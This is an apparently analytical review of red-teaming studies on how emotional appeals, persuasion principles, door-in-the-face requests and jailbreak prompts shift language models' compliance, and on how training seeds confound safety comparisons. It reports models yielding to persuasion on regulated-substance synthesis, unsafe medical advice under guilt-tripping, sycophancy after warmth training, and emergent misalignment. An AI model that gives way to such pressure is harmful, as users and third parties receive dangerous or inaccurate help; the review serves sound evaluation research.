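Claude Opus 4.8 differs from each of the other five models, and three of those differences remain significant after Holm's correction for all 15 pairs. No two of the other five differ significantly. The largest gap among them, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, is 12.2 points with a standard error of 9.2, so the order of those five could easily be due to chance.

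The calculation treats the 18 conversations per condition as independent, but they are six runs of each of three scenarios. It therefore estimates how the two models would compare if someone reran the same three scenarios. A claim about distressed users with other plans has only three results to support it, one per scenario.

If we calculated the 13.5-point difference separately for each of the three scenarios, sampling noise would give those values a standard deviation of about 3.9 × √3 = 6.8 points, even if the scenarios were all alike. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side instead of 1.96, because their spread can't be estimated precisely. The interval would then be 13.5 ± 16.8, or roughly −3 to 30.

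That figure is only a guide, and the real interval is wider if the models respond very differently from one scenario to the next. It could also be narrower, since the difference between the models' scores isn't affected when a scenario draws equally more encouragement from both. The published tables don't split each model's scores by scenario, but Shin and colleagues provide the full transcripts, so someone could work out the split from those.

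Running eighteen scenarios once each would have taken the same number of conversations. With the same noise, the interval for new scenarios would have been about 13.5 ± 8.3, which excludes zero.

A similar limit applies to the average over models. The reported p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁷ implies a standard error of 2.5 points, which assumes that distress affects all six models equally. It clearly doesn't. Treating the six effects as a sample of commercial models gives an average of 12.9 points, with an interval of about 3.5 to 22.4. Distress still raises endorsement on average, but the size of its effect on an untested model is unknown.

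Shin and colleagues also conclude that price doesn't predict susceptibility. The three cheaper models had an average effect of 15.0 points, and the three flagships 10.9. The interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 14 even if every conversation is independent, so flagships could still be considerably less susceptible on average. But being a flagship doesn't guarantee a small effect, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest of all.

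### Decisions with a fixed rule

Chun and Elkins gave models much less room to be swayed. In one of their cases, a lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the right answer is to deny the loan. The emotional version adds a vivid story about housing insecurity and personal danger. The neutral version adds a passage of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. A third version raises the applicant's score to 700 to check that the model then approves the loan.

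They wrote nine such cases, three each about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. Each case had six emotional stories, at three levels of intensity and in two styles, one eloquent and one in clipped fragments. The eight models produced 14,618 usable replies to the emotional and neutral versions, at temperature 0.7 with 20 repeats.

The emotional stories changed the share of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with an interval of −1.7 to +1.4. The whole interval lies within the ±3 points that Chun and Elkins had set as too small to matter, so the result is evidence that the stories made almost no difference, not just a failure to find an effect. More intense stories made no clear difference either. The change was −0.1 points for the mildest stories, +0.6 for the moderate ones and −0.6 for the strongest.

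The interval is wider than it needs to be for these nine cases. Its width matches a calculation that treats every reply as independent, with about a third of decisions favourable. That calculation ignores the pairing, since both versions contain the same nine cases and differences between cases cancel when the versions are compared. A mixed model that removes those differences gives an interval of −0.7 to +0.1. The paper also gives two intervals for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.9 to +1.5 in one table and −4.5 to +3.7 in another, presumably because the tables use different methods.

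This result may not apply to close decisions. When a rule settles the answer, approval rates are close to 0% or 100%, and even an appeal that doubled the odds of approval would barely change them. The same appeal could raise the approval rate in a close decision from 50% to 67%.

Chun and Elkins tested three cases with no clear right answer. The average change was +2.3 points (−2.7 to +7.1). In the case that turned on whether a student had made "substantial progress", it was +8.2 points (−1.5 to +17.9). They rightly treat this as a lead to follow up, since it is one result among many. But its range includes both no effect and an effect larger than Meincke and colleagues' average.

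The check on evidence also limits the result. Models reversed their decisions in 82.2% of the cases where new facts required it, but in only 44.1% and 55.3% for two of the three grade appeals. If a decisive document fails to change a model's decision about half the time, it is unsurprising that a sad story doesn't change it either.

One objection to the study is that its instructions told the models to disregard personal narratives. Chun and Elkins removed those instructions and found a change of +1.0 points (−2.5 to +4.6). When they also removed the rules against such narratives and placed the story among the facts of the case, the change was +2.4 points (−1.1 to +5.8). They describe both changes as within the ±3 margin. The estimates are, but the intervals extend past it, so these tests do not rule out an effect of 4 or 5 points.

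In a later set of five immigration cases, the stories had a small real effect of +0.8 points (+0.4 to +1.1). The effect on Llama 3 8B, which the average over eight models obscured, was +6.1 points, with an interval of +3.2 to +8.7 that lies wholly outside the margin.

The paper's flip rates are harder to interpret. In the main experiment, the decision differed between the emotional and neutral versions in 2.9% of matched pairs, with roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. Chun and Elkins attribute this to random variation. They could check this by comparing neutral replies with other neutral replies to the same text, which would show how often decisions differ without emotional framing.

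In a pilot with stronger stories written by another model, the flip rate rose to 43.2%, while the average decision moved by only 0.6 points. An error in the pairing seems more likely than the stories reversing many decisions in both directions. A third of the cases call for a favourable decision, so replies paired at random across cases would disagree 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 44% of the time.

Chun and Elkins also estimate that framing effects in people are about 100 times as large as the effect they measured. The human figures come from studies of people doing other tasks, such as jurors told to disregard evidence. No people judged these nine cases, so the ratio is only suggestive.

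### Persuasion that is mostly not emotional

Meincke and colleagues asked three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to synthesise six regulated substances. They wrote one persuasive prompt and one matched control for each of seven principles of influence, and ran every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose under all seven principles, but few of the prompts express or appeal to a feeling.

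| Principle | Control | Persuasion | Rise in points | Emotional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: an easier request comes first | 47% | 83% | 36 | No |
| Unity: the user's sister asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 | Partly, through a family tie |
| Social proof: other students ask too | 57% | 76% | 19 | No |
| Authority: Marie Curie asks | 25% | 35% | 10 | No |
| Scarcity: the service is about to restart | 54% | 63% | 9 | Partly, through time pressure |
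| Liking: the user praises the model | 19% | 26% | 7 | Yes, mildly |
| Reciprocity: the user has done some work by hand | 24% | 31% | 7 | No |

The most clearly emotional prompt, praise, is among the weakest. The overall rise of 16 points comes more from commitment and social proof than from emotion, so citing it as the effect of emotional pressure would be a mistake.

Sampling noise is negligible here. If all 126,000 conversations were independent, the 16-point rise would have a margin of error of about half a point. But each of the seven principles has only one pair of prompts, and the rises range from 7 to 36 points. Treating those seven rises as a sample of what persuasive prompts can do gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 26 points for the average rise.

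After a pilot, Meincke and colleagues kept substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This was sensible because it left room to detect an effect of persuasion, but it means the average rise applies to borderline requests. Compliance might not rise at all for requests that the models always refuse.

In all seven control conditions, the same three models were asked for the same six substances without persuasion, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. The standard deviation across the controls is 16 percentage points, as large as the average effect of persuasion.

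Judging by the published example, the control for commitment is the bare question, which succeeded 47% of the time. Four of the seven persuasive prompts succeeded less often, including the one from the user's sister at 45%. Asking as a sister works much better than asking as a stranger in an otherwise identical scene, but it seems to work no better than asking the bare question.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, differed in several ways at once. It tested GPT-4o mini, and persuasion raised average compliance from about 33% to 72%. Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* gives its unity prompt, "I feel like we are family, and you just get me," which was far more emotional than the 2026 replacement.

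Meincke and colleagues attribute the larger early effect to a weaker model and an easier request, which was to insult the user. But the early study also included a request about a drug, and persuasion raised compliance with it from 38.5% to 76.5%, according to figures in Schneier on Security. That is almost the same rise as for insults, so the easier request explains little of the larger effect. The model, the substances and the wordings all changed between the two studies, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

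### A reversal that noise can't explain

The door-in-the-face technique, in which a smaller request follows a refused larger one, isn't emotional. Guilt is one of several disputed explanations for why it works on people, but Jordan's prompts express no feeling. The study is relevant here because its design rules out explanations that the other studies leave open.

Each of Jordan's 60 requests is for one negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. Each model answered each request ten times per condition. After refusing the larger request, Claude Opus 5 became 36.5 points more compliant (interval 28.2 to 45.0), while Gemini 3.1 Pro became 23.0 points less compliant (interval −31.5 to −15.2). Calculated request by request, the difference between these changes is 59.5 points (interval 47.5 to 71.7). The intervals come from resampling whole requests.

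As a further control, Jordan reran the direct and door-in-the-face conditions on all nine models. The effects in the two runs were within 2.5 points of each other on every model. This is a rare direct measurement of how much an influence effect varies between runs, and it shows that the reversal is real for these 60 requests.

The effect didn't carry over to other requests. On 30 prompts from public benchmarks that Claude Opus 5 sometimes refused, compliance was 13.3 points lower with the technique (interval for the change: −33.3 to +6.7). Most of those prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, instead of an opinion. With one reply per condition, the interval is too wide to show that the technique reduces compliance on these prompts, but it rules out an increase close to the gain of 36.5 points.

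The result here also depends on the baseline. When the user first asked a harmless question on the same topic, compliance with the later request fell by an average of 17.8 points. If Jordan had used those conversations as the control instead of a direct request, the conclusion would have changed for five of the nine models.

### Guilt over ten turns

Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship. In one, the user guilt-trips the model to get unsafe medical advice. They ran it five times per model at temperature 1.0, and an automated judge rated the safety of each of the ten replies from 1 to 10.

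GPT-4o averaged 7.58, GPT-5-mini 6.46 and o4-mini 5.84. Every GPT-4o run scored higher than every o4-mini run. If these two models were equally safe, two sets of five runs would separate completely, in either direction, only 2 times in 252, or 0.8%. That is fairly good evidence of a difference on this script. The evidence is weaker when this is treated as one of 42 comparisons of advice safety (14 scripts and three pairs of models), because at least one would separate this way by chance about 28% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

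The test has no neutral version, so it doesn't show what effect the guilt-tripping had. A user who pressed for the same advice politely might have got the same replies. It also uses only one script, so it can't separate the effect of guilt-tripping in general from the effect of these ten messages.

The averages don't show how the advice changed during the conversation. Scores for all three models dropped sharply at the second turn. GPT-4o's and GPT-5-mini's scores recovered, while o4-mini's stayed at 3 to 4 from the fourth turn to the seventh. A tester who scored only the last reply would have missed the failure, because scores rose again once the user applied less pressure.

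For their overall comparison, Keeman and Keeman average the scores within each conversation, so that ten turns don't count as ten results. They treat the 70 conversations per model as independent, though they come from 14 scripts run five times each. The scoring tool belongs to the first author's company, and no one had yet compared its ratings with those of human experts.

Replies to a distressed user also varied between runs in another script, in which a 17-year-old reveals a history of self-harm and the judge rates how well the model recognises the crisis. In the second and third turns, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 with a standard deviation of 3.3 across five runs with identical user messages, and it missed the crisis in two of them. With only five runs, the standard error of that average is about 1.5 points.

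### Models, tasks, wordings or noise?

Noise may explain some of the rankings, such as the order of the five susceptible models in Shin and colleagues' study. It doesn't explain why the studies disagree, because the near-zero effect of hardship stories and the 16-point effect of persuasion both come from thousands of replies.

Differences between models don't explain that disagreement either, because both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Hardship stories changed their decisions by −0.2 and +0.7 points, but all seven persuasion principles made both models more compliant. A difference in the tasks or the techniques must explain the disagreement.

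The tasks are the more likely cause. Meincke and colleagues selected requests that the models sometimes accepted and sometimes refused, while Chun and Elkins wrote cases where a rule determines the answer. But the studies also used different techniques, so this is a guess. Adding the hardship stories to the drug requests, or the persuasion techniques to the loan applications, would show whether the tasks or the techniques mattered more.

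Models do differ when the task and text stay the same, though not in a way that makes one of them generally robust. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear both in Shin and colleagues' study and in Jordan's:

| Model | Distress, change in endorsement | Door in the face, change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.1 | +13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +22.6 | −23.0 |

Each model resisted the approach that worked on the other. The outcomes aren't on the same scale, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared, but their directions show that a ranking of models under one kind of pressure may be reversed under another.

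The wording of a technique can matter as much as its type. Meincke and colleagues' commitment prompt, which builds up from an easier request, raised GPT-5 mini's compliance with a drug request by 33.1 points. Jordan's door-in-the-face prompts, which work down from a harder request, raised the same model's compliance by a non-significant 5.2 points. Jordan argues that rankings of techniques depend on how the experimenter words each one, and Meincke and colleagues give a similar warning about their own seven principles.

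### The spread across wordings of one appeal

The main results of these five studies don't include how much the effect varies between wordings of the same appeal. Shin and colleagues wrote one distressed script per scenario, so a difference in results between two scripts could come from the scenario or the wording.

Chun and Elkins came closest to measuring paraphrase sensitivity. Their eloquent and clipped stories have the same content and intensity, which makes them two wordings of one appeal. With 20 repeats, the rate for a single story can have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, but pooling all nine cases and eight models could give an estimate of the spread between wordings. That spread would probably be tiny in cases that a rule decides. Miao and colleagues' 48 pairs of openings would allow a similar estimate for short statements of distress.

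For now, the most useful number is the standard deviation of 16 points across Meincke and colleagues' control prompts. Those prompts differ in setting as well as wording, and none is meant to be emotional, so different phrasings of one plea would probably vary less. If phrasings did vary that much on borderline requests, a compliance rate measured with a single plea would have a standard error of 16 points as an estimate for pleas of that kind, however many times the tester repeated it. Averaging over ten pleas would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

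## When can a training method take credit for a difference?

All of these results describe finished models, but a developer who trains a model to withstand emotional appeals usually wants to claim that the training method makes models more robust. Sending the trained model more prompts can show that it is more robust than another model, but not how a second model trained the same way would behave, because the seed, the order of the training data and small choices in the set-up also affect the result.

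### Three runs of each method

Suppose a laboratory trains three models with method A and three with method B, changing only the seed between runs. Under the same emotional framing, the A models comply with 12%, 18% and 24% of requests, and the B models with 8%, 12% and 16%. The means are 18% and 12%, and the standard deviations between runs are 6 and 4 points. The 6-point difference between the means has a standard error of

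√(6²/3 + 4²/3) = 4.2 points.

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.9 standard errors on either side rather than the usual 1.96, so it runs from roughly −6 to 18 points. The results don't establish that B is the better method.

More prompts wouldn't change this, because the models trained with each method would still differ from one another. If each model had answered 1,000 prompts, pooling the 3,000 answers per method would give an interval of about 4 to 8 points, but that interval would describe only these six models.

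A lab that ran each training method only once could have found anything from a 16-point advantage for B (24% against 8%) to a 4-point advantage for A (12% against 16%). If the true difference is 6 points and runs vary this much, detecting it with 80% power takes about 13 runs of each method.

### How much do identical training runs differ?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of ordinary questions and answers that excluded safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different seeds and saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. They then tested every checkpoint on 440 plain harmful requests.

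The widest spread came from Llama after four passes through one dataset, where five models that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests at temperature 0.7. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation near 4 points. Some of that is sampling noise in the replies, and the other set-ups varied less. But if runs vary this much, the difference between single runs of two methods has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and a difference below about 11 points could be due to the seed.

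Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, also adds variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 small models that other researchers had pretrained, three for each of 25 text collections. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. The resulting 150 models each gave 20 replies to 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a refusal. The prompts weren't specifically emotional.

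| Source of differences in average compliance | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Order of the safety-training examples | 19% | 11% to 37% |

A single model's compliance rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of the average for its text collection. If the same split applies to that error, about 2.7 points come from the pretraining run and 2.1 from the order of the safety examples. If two safety-training methods were each tried once on the same pretrained model, their compliance rates would then have to differ by about 6 points to stand out from this variation, or by nearly 10 if the pretrained models were different. These figures use the automatic judge's labels, which put average compliance at 53%. A correction based on human labels lowered that average to about 28%.

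Reusing the seed doesn't reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the correlation in prompt success among the three versions was 0.84, only slightly higher than the 0.81 among models from different seeds. Among copies of one pretrained model with different safety-training seeds, the correlation was 0.985.

The spread also depends on the measure. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in unsafe replies but 8.0 points in refusals of harmless prompts. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of one configuration differed by 20 points in refusal rate. The test had only ten prompts, so the difference was two replies, too few to show how much the runs themselves differed.

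Large effects can still exceed run-to-run variation. *DACE* (2026) compares two safety-training methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three training runs per method. The differences on its core safety measures were 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds. The paper treats the smaller differences in instruction following and in compliance with harmless requests as noise.

### Models trained to be warm

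Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied a training method that may make models more sensitive to emotion. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. They measured the share of wrong answers to factual questions, including medical ones, which is not an attack success rate. The warm and original models refused plain harmful requests from AdvBench at similar rates.

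The researchers added statements of sadness, anger or happiness to the questions, five for each emotion, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" for sadness. Other additions expressed deference, closeness to the model or high stakes. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points on questions without an addition and by 11.9 points on questions with a sad statement. Anger and happiness didn't significantly change the effect of the training.

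*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of this study, gives the results for each model. The table shows how many points higher each warm model's error rate was than its original's.

| Base model | No addition | Sadness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | +12.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | +11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | +6.7 |
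| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | −6.0 |

Sadness made the effect of warmth training larger on three models and smaller on two. The five changes average +4.6 points, with an interval of −5.6 to 14.7 if we treat them as a sample of what would happen on other models.

The preprint's own interval is much narrower. In its regression, sadness multiplies the effect of warmth training on the odds of an error by 1.30, with an interval of 1.22 to 1.40. The regression treats the answers as independent and the models as fixed. It is good evidence about these five warm models on average, but little evidence about how another warm model would behave.

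The evidence that warmth training itself causes errors is stronger. All five models made more errors after it, both with sadness added and with nothing added. The average increase was 11.3 points with sadness (interval across models 3.0 to 19.7) and 6.8 points with nothing added (−0.4 to 13.9, which just includes zero).

### Can five base models replace five training runs?

Ibrahim and colleagues analysed one warm version of each of five base models. Each result therefore partly reflects chance in that training run, and the spread across the five reflects both chance and real differences between base models. Five runs on five base models are better evidence of what the method usually does than five runs on one base model.

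It's unclear why the models differ. Sadness may have reduced the effect on Mistral Small because of something in that model or in that particular training run. The changes in the table have a standard deviation of 8 points, which is probably too large to come from seeds alone. The studies of refusals suggest that seeds account for 2 to 4 points, but they used smaller models and measured a different outcome. Training two or three more warm versions of Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B would directly test whether the difference comes from the model or the run.

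In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated training across models and seeds to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour on unrelated topics. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where other researchers had first reported it, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently across seeds. With one run per model, they couldn't have distinguished a model that reliably shows the effect from one that shows it occasionally.

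### Matched controls

Any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, so a method needs a control that differs only in the part that is supposed to matter. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the harm from warmth. The control was less closely matched for GPT-4o, whose cold version needed a lower learning rate because its training was less stable.

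Datasets with the same number of examples can still differ in data volume. Fraser and colleagues used 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each of their two datasets, but one had much longer texts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on the dataset with longer texts cost $37.95, against $17.42 for the other.

The natural control for training against emotional appeals is a model trained on the same number of harmful requests in neutral wording, with the same refusals. Without this control, a lower attack success rate might come only from extra practice in refusing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the judge, so both models also have to be tested with the same benchmark and judge.

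*SafeEvo* (2026) tests a method that fine-tunes only a selected part of the model, and compares it with controls that fine-tune randomly selected parts of the same size. On Llama, the worst of the method's four runs had an attack success rate of 8.81%, and the best of 18 random controls had 11.32%. So the two groups don't overlap, but the gap is only four replies on 159 prompts.

Using the same base model for both methods removes a large source of variation, but it has to be exactly the same model. According to Chang and colleagues, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that models that shared all but the last part of their pretraining refused differently after identical further training.

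The benefit of pairing can be large. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example had started from three pretrained models and trained each with both methods, and that the results for methods A and B were 12% and 8%, 18% and 12%, and 24% and 16%. The differences are 4, 6 and 8 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and the 95% interval runs from 1 to 11 points. Because this interval excludes zero, the same six results are now evidence that method B gives a lower attack success rate. The pairs have to come from the experimental design, because sorting two unrelated sets of results from lowest to highest would produce a similar pattern.

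### Choosing a checkpoint

Reporting the training checkpoint that does best on the test set makes the method look better than it is, because part of that checkpoint's lead over the others is luck. The same bias arises when reporting the top-ranked of several models. Sending every checkpoint the same requests reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the second pass through the data for every model. They based this choice on the warmth of replies to 1,500 separate prompts, not on the error rates they wanted to measure.

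*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt-based defence blocked 98.3% of attacks on the data used to select it and 94% on new data. The judge also changed between the two measurements, so selection may explain only part of the drop.

The stopping point can affect results even without selection bias. *Safety for Whom?* found that further training often made models refuse fewer harmless requests but comply with more harmful ones. If one method stops early and the other late, the difference in their results may come from the amount of training. Both methods need the same stopping rule, fixed before the test.

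### Emotional templates the model hasn't seen

A model trained to refuse requests in 20 emotional templates may have learned only to recognise those 20 texts. To claim robustness to emotional appeals, the tester needs templates that were absent from training. Chang and colleagues removed any test prompt that overlapped with their safety-training data, using a check for shared sequences of eight tokens. A paraphrased plea would pass that check. Holding out whole kinds of appeal is safer, for example by training on guilt and urgency and testing on affection and distress.

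Ibrahim and colleagues used handwritten statements, while their training data came from ordinary conversations. But their method wasn't meant to protect models from emotion, so the study doesn't show whether such protection carries over to new appeals. None of the other training studies described here tests this either.

How the tester picks the new templates can also favour one model. A template chosen because it worked well on the untreated model tends to work less well on any other model. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a second model, which had been pretrained separately on the same text and given the same safety training. The prompts worked about 7% less often on the second model. The same template, out of 91, was the best on both models in only 27% of such pairs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training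 seed. A tester should therefore choose templates without looking at either model's results, and use several.

### When there is money for only one large run

A laboratory that trains one large model can still claim that this model is more robust than its predecessor on the tested requests and templates. That claim is more relevant to the model's users than a claim about the training method. It holds for the released weights whether the method, the data order or luck produced the improvement.

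The laboratory needs an estimate of how much runs vary before it can credit the method with a difference. Repeating only the safety training takes much less computation than repeating pretraining, which took about 15,000 GPU hours per run for a set of 7-billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues cite. But if the method is meant to work on newly pretrained models too, repeating only the safety training will understate the variation.

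Another option is to repeat the whole comparison on a smaller model. *DACE* does this, with three seeds at 7 billion parameters and none at 14 billion. If the small runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the large ones vary about as much, then one large run of each method would have to differ by more than 8 points before the difference could be credited to the training method. The laboratory should state its assumption that large models vary about as much as small ones.

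Resampling replies from a finished model is no substitute for retraining it from several seeds. *SHARD* (2026) could not retrain every model this way, so it drew five replies per prompt from a fixed model, and it notes that this measures only sampling variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trains once for each of 104 combinations of model and training data, and acknowledges that its intervals leave out variation between training runs.
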